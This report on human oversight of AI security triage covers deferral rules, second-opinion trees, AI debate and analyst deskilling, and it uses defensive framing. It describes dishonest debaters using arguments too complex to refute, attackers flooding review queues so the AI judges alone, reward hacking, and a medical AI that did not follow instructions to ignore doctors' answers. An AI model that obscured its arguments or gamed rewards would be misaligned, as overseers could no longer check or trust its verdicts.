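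### What happens when people make the same mistakes

Two analysts in the same SOC look at the same logs, and they often share the same training and playbook. Berger and colleagues model this overlap by having the tie-breaker copy the analyst's answer in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest. They measure it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracy, and 1 when they always agree. For two equally accurate people, κ equals the share of cases in which one copies the other.

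The table applies this to 10,000 cases, with analysts who are right 85 percent of the time and an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. The last row uses a different kind of overlap, in which people tend to fail on the same cases as the AI.

| Assumption | AI errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mistakes unrelated | 361 | 214 | 96.5% |
| Tie-breaker copies the analyst in 30% of cases | 380 | 577 | 93.0% |
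| People are right on only half of the AI's errors | 125 | 164 | 94.6% |

Either kind of overlap puts the tree below the AI's own 95 percent. Copying does more damage because the tie-breaker is there to stop bad overrides, and one who repeats the analyst's mistakes lets those overrides through. In this example, a κ above about 0.13 eliminates the gain.

Real decisions show more overlap than that formula allows. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six sets of past judgments, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. It beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. But the AI alone beat the tree in all six, even in the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people. The comparison favored the tree, because the researchers had set the AI's decision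 threshold to maximize the tree's score. In five of the six sets, people's answers matched each other's more closely than they matched the AI's.

A SOC can reduce the overlap between the analyst's mistakes and the tie-breaker's by giving them different evidence. If the analyst reads the email and the tie-breaker phones purchasing, they are much less likely to make the same mistake than if both read the email.

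### The tree against AI advice

A tree that does worse than the AI alone could still do better than full review. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision, using ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and judging news headlines.

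The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. It also caught a larger share of positive cases, such as cancers, in every dataset, but did better on negative cases in only half of them. This is encouraging for defenders, who usually care more about missed threats than about false alarms. The tree needed a tie-breaker in 20 to 49 percent of cases.

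The gain came from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own judgment adopted it only 34 percent of the time. Tie-breakers, who judged the case without seeing the advice, sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right. But tie-breakers did worse when the AI was wrong, going against it only 47 percent of the time, while people who saw the advice rejected it 80 percent of the time.

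Tie-breakers were right much less often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, presumably because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, tie-breakers would have been right about equally often in both situations.

In 100 typical cases, the AI disagreed with the person in 34, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. The table applies the average rates to these 34 cases.

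| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (of 21) | Right when the AI is wrong (of 13) | Total right (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who sees the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A tie-breaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody, the AI's answer stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On these rough averages, the tree gets 3.5 more cases in 100 right than AI advice does, which is close to the pooled estimate, but it is only as accurate as the AI alone. The AIs in these datasets were right 77 percent of the time, and one was ChatGPT 3.5 judging headlines. A current model would be right in more of the disagreements, so accepting its answer would be more accurate than using the tree.

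The tree worked badly where people could hardly do the task. In 16 further comparisons, people also saw the AI's explanation or extra information such as its accuracy. The tree won 11, roughly tied two and lost three. All three losses were on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people 51 percent, so a tie-breaker would do little better than chance. People with advice could have matched the tree on that task by accepting the advice more often, without being any better at telling when it was wrong.

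The choice of tie-breaker also mattered. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. When the tie-breaker came from the top third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than AI advice if the first judge came from the bottom third and 5.6 points more accurate if the first judge also came from the top third. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom third, the tree was 1 to 3 points less accurate than AI advice. A SOC would therefore do better to have junior analysts judge first and keep its senior analysts for disagreements.

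The researchers took judgments that people had already made without AI, paired them in every possible way and calculated what the tree would have decided. Nobody in these datasets worked in a tree, where people might behave differently. An analyst who knows that a tie-breaker will catch some mistakes might put in less effort. A tie-breaker in a live SOC would also know that every case in the queue had caused a disagreement, and could often guess what the AI had said. Either effect could make a live tree less accurate than the calculated results.

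### What the tree might do with phishing reports

No trial has tested the tree on security alerts, but the error rates of Bono's unaided analysts allow an estimate. Those analysts flagged 83 percent of the threats that the agent missed. The tree recovers such a threat only if the analyst and the tie-breaker both flag it. If each does so 83 percent of the time and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the tree recovers 0.83², or 69 percent, of the threats that the agent misses.

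The table returns to the earlier scenario of 500 reports, 100 of them malicious, and uses the trial's scoring.

| Who decides | Threats caught | False alarms | Points | Emails people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80 | 20 | 700 | 0 |
| Full review | 81 | 64 | 661 | 500 |
| Separate judgments, and either one can flag | 97 | 153 | 633 | 500 |
| Tree | 91 | 61 | 703 | 675 |
| Tree, tie-breaker copies the analyst in 30% of cases | 88 | 86 | 668 | 675 |

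The tree catches 10 more threats than full review with slightly fewer false alarms, though people read 35 percent more emails. Compared with the agent alone, it catches 11 more threats and raises 41 more false alarms. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a missed threat is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm, not counting the analysts' time. If the tie-breaker copies the analyst in 30 percent of cases, the break-even ratio rises to about 8, and the tree is only a little better than full review.

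These figures share the trial's weaknesses, including planted misses and analysts without local knowledge.

A SOC can also adjust how cautious the tree is by changing the AI's threshold. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes the two extremes. If the AI flags everything, the tree clears an email only when both people clear it. If the AI flags nothing, the tree flags an email only when both people flag it. A SOC that worries mainly about missed threats would choose a setting closer to the first.

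Because no setting saves labor, a busy SOC would have to reserve the tree for a small group of cases, such as emails about new bank details. Even there, the tree doesn't catch the AI's mistake if the analyst makes the same one, because the case closes when they agree.

### Does it matter whose opinion comes first?

Many organizations would rather leave the final decision with one person than bring in a tie-breaker. They can still choose whether that person sees the AI's answer before or after forming a judgment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026, first issued in 2025), tested both orders with 70 American doctors, using a version of GPT-4 the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis.

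The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI produced its own analysis and compared it with theirs, and the doctors could then revise their answers. Physicians who didn't know where each answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

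| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone had a median score of 89.5 percent, apparently rounded to 90 in the abstract. It did not score significantly higher than the doctors who used it, but its score is based on only 30 answers. There was no sign that adding a doctor improved the score.

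The three-point gap between the two orders could also be due to chance, since the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percent better, a statistically significant difference. This is some evidence against the common advice to always commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

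But the AI's second opinion was less independent than the researchers intended. They had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers when forming its own, and it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them beforehand, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An AI adds less when it repeats the doctor's ideas, but seeing its analysis still helped more often than it hurt, with scores on the diagnosis and next steps rising in 52 cases and falling in 12.

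A SOC can easily avoid this problem by running the AI on the raw alert and saving its verdict before the AI sees anything the analyst has written. The trial doesn't show how much that would improve the result, and its task, a written diagnosis with several parts, differs from deciding whether to close or escalate an alert. Even if it doesn't improve accuracy, having analysts answer first produces the record of unaided decisions that a SOC needs to train a deferral rule.

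### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

Independent judgments add little when the person is much weaker than the AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for this situation in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still pick the right answer.

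*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. The argument narrows until it depends on which version of a software library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. A debate about Dana's email could narrow in the same way to whether the supplier has changed banks.

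Recent experiments with human judges are fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent when they questioned two models arguing opposite sides. With a single AI adviser arguing for one side, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

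Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). The gain looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, that group had about 92 people, so its final score has a margin of error of around ten points and may not be much better than guessing.

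Combining several judges' votes improved accuracy more than having the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes in small groups by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. In the groups that discussed the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. This supports keeping a tie-breaker from conferring with the analyst.

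The single adviser in both studies is a poor stand-in for an AI that sorts security alerts, because the researchers assigned it a side and it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Someone who always accepted its answer would have been right about half the time, while someone who always accepted a good triage AI's answer might be right 95 percent of the time. The experiments show that debate is better than one-sided persuasion, but not that it is better than a person checking an accurate AI, or than the AI alone.

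Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer comparison, though with AI models as judges. One model answered a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them.

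Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A SOC could therefore try a simpler version, in which a separate AI writes one critique of each proposed verdict and an analyst reads both. Before relying on it, the SOC would need to check that the critic spots wrong verdicts better than its analysts do, and that analysts verify what the critic says.

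AI judges were less dependable than people in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated people with different beliefs were more accurate after debate than human judges, at 78.5 percent compared with 70.1. If AI judges are better on security cases too, debate could improve the AI's verdicts without giving people a useful part in them. Some researchers already use debate this way to train models, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that it made models less likely to earn high scores without doing the task as intended.

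### Arguments that nobody can check

The main objection to debate is that a false argument can be too complicated to refute. Barnes and Christiano ran into this in experiments with human debaters, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones. The honest opponent may know there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it, which leaves the judge with no reason to reject the argument.

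In a debate over a suspicious network connection, a model arguing that the connection is harmless could attribute it to a chain of 50 routine events, each of which would take an hour to trace. Its opponent could be sure that the chain as a whole is implausible and still not know which link is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a version of debate that makes this tactic less effective. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. To win, the prover must identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can find the flaw in a complicated argument, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the smaller claims, and the argument fails because the prover can't show that any one of them is unreasonable.

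In prover-estimator debate, an honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. However, correct arguments also fail if slight shifts in the probabilities of their smaller claims would change the conclusion. The proof is about idealized debaters and assumes that the judge answers the final small question correctly. A SOC could still apply the same principle and refuse to close a case on an explanation that nobody can check. Analysts would then have to investigate some harmless but complicated network activity, and an attacker could create more of it to keep them busy.

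## What happens to reviewers who see only the hard or rare cases?

Deferral rules and second-opinion protocols rely on estimates of human accuracy, which usually come from people working through an ordinary mix of cases. Once an AI handles the easy cases, analysts get fewer, harder cases, with less routine practice and less feedback, so their accuracy may change.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which often means taking over when something has gone wrong. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, but the operator has had less practice. Automating the easy parts of the job can make the remaining parts harder, because manual skills fade without use and people develop a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results.

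The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors wouldn't have that experience. A SOC could have the same problem, because tier 1 analysts learn what normal activity looks like by closing routine alerts. If the AI closes those alerts, the SOC has to find another way to train its future senior analysts.

Her paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it's partly about emergencies where an operator has seconds or minutes to act, whereas an analyst who receives a deferred email usually has time to look things up. But three of the effects that could make analysts less accurate have been studied elsewhere: missing rare targets, losing skills and getting tired.

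### Rare threats are easier to miss

How rare threats become for a person depends on which cases the AI sends them. In the invented queue, the shares are very different:

| What the person reads | Reports | Threats | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Reports the AI flagged | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Cases the AI closed | 880 | 10 | 1.1% |

Someone who reviews flagged reports sees threats constantly. The auditor, who reads closed cases, is the one looking for something rare.

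Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect of rarity in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal screening queue. Only about 1 percent of the cases that the 14 radiologists read showed cancer, even with these additions, and they missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, with cancer in half the cases, and missed only 12 percent. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found seven of them.

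The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the session, on 27 percent of the healthy cases compared with 20 percent in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance. So they may have become more willing to call something cancer rather than better at seeing it. The session also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew it was a study and no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful than in the clinic.

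Kaspersky, a security company, describes an email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails that participants handled were malicious. The rarer the malicious emails were, the harder people found it to spot them. But the experiment had only 33 participants, all students.

A SOC that tests its auditors on a queue full of threats will overestimate how many they catch in real closed cases, where threats are rarer. Bono's unaided analysts caught 83 percent of the planted misses when a fifth of their emails were malicious. If that rate fell in the same proportion as the radiologists' did, it would be about 66 percent. A clean audit of 1,000 cases would then be consistent with up to about 4.1 missed threats a day, instead of 3.3, in the SOC that closes 900 cases a day.

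### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. During a trial there, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

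The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 procedures after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

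The study didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits.

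The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those procedures, also below the 28.4 percent from before they had the AI, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors' own performance fell by more than the AI could make up for, or something about the patients or the workload changed.

A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

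| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, though, a drop of about 5 points is within the margin of error. The inexperienced doctors had up to two years to improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss.

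The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. The effect could therefore be temporary. A SOC would be closer to the Polish study, since its analysts would handle deferred cases while the AI continued to sort everything else.

Some weak evidence also points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who first learned with AI got better results later, but it studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI is. None of this research shows how quickly analysts would forget how to investigate an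 alert, so a SOC should treat skill loss as a risk to measure.

### Fatigue

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists had a specificity of 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 for every 100 healthy cases. Something other than fatigue could explain the change, but it is large enough to affect how many cases a SOC should defer.

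Mou and colleagues also examined a project in which people labeled simple pictures. They found nine people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, though all nine had passed the project's attention checks.

Selective routing could reduce fatigue because analysts read fewer cases, or worsen it because they no longer get quick, easy ones between the hard ones. Too little activity is also a problem. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An analyst who only watches the AI's decisions is therefore a poor safeguard, even when fully rested.

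### How much work can people take?

The workload from deferral is easy to calculate:

staff hours = alerts × share deferred × minutes per alert / 60

If a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and analysts spend six minutes on each one the AI defers to them, they need 100 staff hours a day when it defers 10 percent and 20 hours when it defers 2 percent. The actual hours could be higher if six minutes is the average for all alerts, because the AI defers the hard ones, which are likely to take longer.

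| Share deferred | Alerts for people | At 6 minutes each | At 15 minutes | At 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 20 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 5% | 500 | 50 hours | 125 hours | 250 hours |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 hours | 250 hours | 500 hours |

If deferred alerts take 30 minutes each, deferring 2 percent of alerts creates as much work as deferring 10 percent at six minutes each. A SOC should therefore time its analysts on deferred alerts before it sets a threshold.

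An average day is also a poor basis for planning, because attacks come in bursts. Suppose the SOC has 25 hours of review time a day and normally needs 20. Then a phishing campaign raises alerts to 15,000 a day for three days, and the AI defers 4 percent of them instead of 2 because the emails are unfamiliar.

1. People now receive 600 alerts a day, which take 60 hours at six minutes each.
2. The backlog grows by 35 hours a day and reaches 105 hours after three days.
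3. If analysts work in order of arrival, an email that joins the queue at that point waits about four days.
4. When the campaign ends, the SOC has only five spare hours a day, so it needs 21 days to clear the backlog.

If Dana's email arrived on the third day, she might pay the criminals long before anyone phoned purchasing. The SOC could tell its analysts to work faster, but they would probably make more mistakes. It could also let the AI decide more cases alone, but then people would check a smaller share of doubtful cases during an attack than at any other time.

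### Deferral rules that account for people and queues

The basic deferral rule compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's, which it assumes is constant. Mou and colleagues' system instead learns how a person's accuracy usually rises and falls over a session, and it can also use the results of the person's recent cases. It defers less when the person is likely to be tired.

The main tests used simulated experts. For picture labeling, the researchers modeled these on how three real people's accuracy changed, and the new rule was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate overall than ordinary deferral. When they replayed 200 real answers from each person, the gains were 0.8, 1.8 and 3.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. In a separate test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare, so those gains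 don't indicate what a hospital could expect.

Almost all the improvement in the picture test came from knowing the usual pattern. Without feedback on recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. If analysts tire predictably, a SOC might get much of the benefit just by sending them fewer cases late in a shift. Feedback becomes more useful when someone departs from the usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired analyst, it can't detect that the analyst has recovered.

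Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the queue to the decision. Their rule defers a case when

P(AI is wrong) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting

Sending a case to a reviewer also delays later cases, so the penalty for the extra waiting grows with the backlog. In the experiments, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a review a penalty of 0.25. If reviews were immediate, the system would defer any case the AI had less than a 75 percent chance of getting right. With the slower reviewers in the main tests, that cutoff is at most about 69 percent, and it drops as cases pile up. Once eight cases are waiting, the queue is full and the AI has to answer the next one, however low its chance of being right.

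These experts were also simulated, and the researchers assumed they were always right. The cases were math and medical exam questions answered by small language models. When reviews were slow, the method generally cost much less than rules that ignored the queue.

The system also has to learn how much to trust the AI's confidence, which was unreliable on the medical questions. A version that used it without adjustment had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version, which learned from completed reviews.

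Under a rule like this, an attacker who flooded the queue with harmless messages would delay reviews and also lower the cutoff, so the AI might judge the real attack alone. A SOC could protect itself by reserving some review time for its riskiest cases, such as requests to change bank details, but Saketos and colleagues didn't test that.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-tested remedy addresses people's tendency to miss rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in only 10 percent of the real searches. When the researchers added 50 searches with known answers and feedback, students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

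In further experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the added targets matched the real ones. Planted test cases, which a SOC can already use to measure its auditors, might therefore also help those auditors catch familiar threats, but probably not new kinds of attack. Other results are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which only one of seven remedies, bursts of frequent targets, worked, and it increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets was no better for catching real ones than having two people screen.

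Reserving a share of ordinary cases for people is still a proposal. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. In a SOC, analysts could investigate 50 randomly chosen closed cases a day without seeing the AI's verdict. At six minutes each, this would add five hours, or a quarter, to the 20 hours needed to review 2 percent of alerts. The cases could also serve as an audit if somebody investigates them fully afterwards and tells the analysts what they got wrong.

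A similar idea is to have people work without the AI from time to time. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend scheduled periods with the AI off and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. The checks would at least reveal a decline. But after AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their procedures without it, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the AI caused that fall, unaided work alone wasn't enough to prevent it.

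The evidence for rotating analysts between tasks is only indirect. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which trainee radiologists got worse over each workday and partly recovered after a midday break, but recovered less towards the end of the week. That supports breaks and limits on long sessions, but it doesn't show that rotation would help. Mou and colleagues also suggest sending each case to whichever expert is most reliable at the time. That could improve accuracy in the short term, but if the same few analysts got all the hard cases, the others would never learn to handle them.

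Capacity-aware routing has worked in simulations, but when there isn't enough time to review every case, it only determines which ones go unreviewed. A SOC can sometimes avoid leaving cases unreviewed by making it safe for them to wait. Bainbridge recommended shutting a plant down automatically when that was simple and cheap, instead of relying on an operator to rescue it. For Dana's email, the equivalent would be to block the link and hold any payment to the new account until someone has phoned the supplier.

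## Does a person who sees only some cases still exercise meaningful oversight?

An auditor who checks 50 of the closed cases in the invented queue may have more control than a reviewer who approves all 1,000 reports. The auditor may have an afternoon to investigate and the power to change what the AI is allowed to close. A reviewer with one minute per report and no way to reach purchasing will probably let Dana's email through.

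*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, because a person is nominally in charge, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm those algorithms cause.

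Green would instead put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. A company sorting its own email hardly needs public approval, but it can provide similar evidence by testing its reviewers before it relies on them.

### Five conditions and how to test them

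*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have an action available that would prevent the harm, know when to take it, be able to carry it out, and want to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the design of the job affects these conditions, since people who find the role satisfying are more likely to want to do it well.

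For a SOC, it's more practical to divide these into five conditions that somebody can test.

An overseer first needs the facts that would expose an error. A SOC can check for this by counting how many of the AI's known mistakes an analyst could have spotted from the material on the screen. If the AI misjudged Dana's email, an analyst couldn't tell from the screen, because only purchasing knows whether the supplier has changed banks.

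Competence means recognizing errors without spoiling right answers. Planted cases can measure both, provided they include correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

Suppose ten analysts work eight hours each and have to review 4,484 alerts a day, the average in the survey that Mohsin and colleagues cite. They have about 64 seconds per alert, which isn't enough time to phone anyone.

The fourth condition is the authority to stop or reverse the AI's actions soon enough to make a difference. The SOC can test this with a drill in which an analyst tries to reopen a closed case at two in the morning. An analyst who has to wait for a manager to wake up doesn't have that authority in practice.

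Responsibility means that a named person answers for the outcome, but only for the parts that the other four conditions let that person control. An analyst who must answer for every closed ticket but gets 64 seconds per alert would take the blame without having much control. A good test is to pick a missed threat and ask who chose the threshold that let the AI close it.

### How the four arrangements compare

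The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and an organization's own tests could change any of them.

| | Information | Competence | Time | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Partial: every case, but with the AI's verdict attached | Weak where the AI is the better judge | Weak at high volume | Strong over each case | Clear, but often unfair |
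| AI-first triage | Strong on flagged cases, none on closed cases without audits | Partial: little practice on ordinary cases | Strong | Strong on flagged cases, late on closed ones | Belongs with whoever sets the threshold |
| Deferral | Strong on deferred cases, none on the rest without audits | Partial: depends on who gets which cases | Strong until alerts surge | Strong on deferred cases, late on the rest | Divided between the analyst and the owner of the rule |
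| Second-opinion protocol | Strong: people judge before seeing the verdict | Strong if people make different mistakes | Weak: often more than one reading per case | Partial: may take two people to overrule the AI | Divided among the people who judge |

Full review is rated strong only for authority, because reviewers can reverse any verdict. But Bono's trial suggests that they often won't reverse a verdict of "harmless" when it is wrong.

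AI-first triage leaves people with plenty of time for the flagged cases. But without audits, they know nothing about the 88 percent of the hypothetical queue that the AI closes, so they don't oversee that part. Random audits raise the rating for information from none to partial and give analysts some practice on ordinary cases.

Deferral has the same gap. Its competence rating depends on whether the rule sends analysts cases they can judge or simply any case the AI is uncertain about.

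The second-opinion ratings are for the hybrid confirmation tree, which protects independent judgment best. But the tree takes some authority away from each analyst, because an analyst who is certain that the AI is wrong still can't overrule it unless the tie-breaker agrees.

### Control over cases and control over the system

The table's ratings for authority mostly concern individual cases. People can also control the system as a whole by setting thresholds, deciding which actions the AI may take alone, ordering audits and switching the AI off.

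Reviewing every case doesn't guarantee this second kind of control. A reviewer could correct the AI on the same supplier's emails 40 times in a week and still have no way to change how it handles the next one. An auditor who finds one such mistake among 50 closed cases might get the SOC to stop the AI from closing any report of an email about new bank details, including reports that nobody would have audited.

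System-level control can also be ineffective. If audit results go into a monthly report that nobody with authority reads, the auditors are only keeping records. A SOC can avoid this by deciding in advance which audit result will make it tighten a threshold and who must tighten it.

Switching the AI off also requires people who can take over its work. In the SOC whose AI closes 900 cases a day, a complete shutdown would give analysts another 90 hours of work daily, at six minutes per case. A manager who doesn't have those hours available will hesitate to shut the AI off. Turning off automatic closure for one kind of case is more realistic. If 50 of the 900 cases concern bank details, analysts would need five hours a day to handle them.

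### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, as the Act defines them, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate," to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These requirements cover the information, competence and authority that overseers need fairly well, but they don't mention time.

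Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to override the system "in any particular situation," but it doesn't generally require them to review every case. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use." The article does require a check of each match in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, which suggests that the drafters left this requirement out elsewhere on purpose. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

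AI-first triage could therefore be compatible with Article 14. But overseers can hardly notice anomalies in the cases the AI closes if nobody reviews any of them, so some kind of audit seems necessary.

The clause on over-reliance may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance, and that regulators will struggle to enforce a duty about awareness. Bono's trial gives this view some support, since many analysts accepted the planted misses even though he had told them the agent's error rate.

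Most security triage appears to fall outside Article 14. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines also exclude them. The Commission gives an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as an example of a system that does count.

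Some defensive systems could still fall under other high-risk categories, such as employment and law enforcement. An AI that sorts Dana's email is probably not high-risk, but one that monitors her behavior to judge whether she is stealing data might be. The cybersecurity exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so an AI that can shut down a hospital server might fall outside Article 14 even though a shutdown could harm patients.

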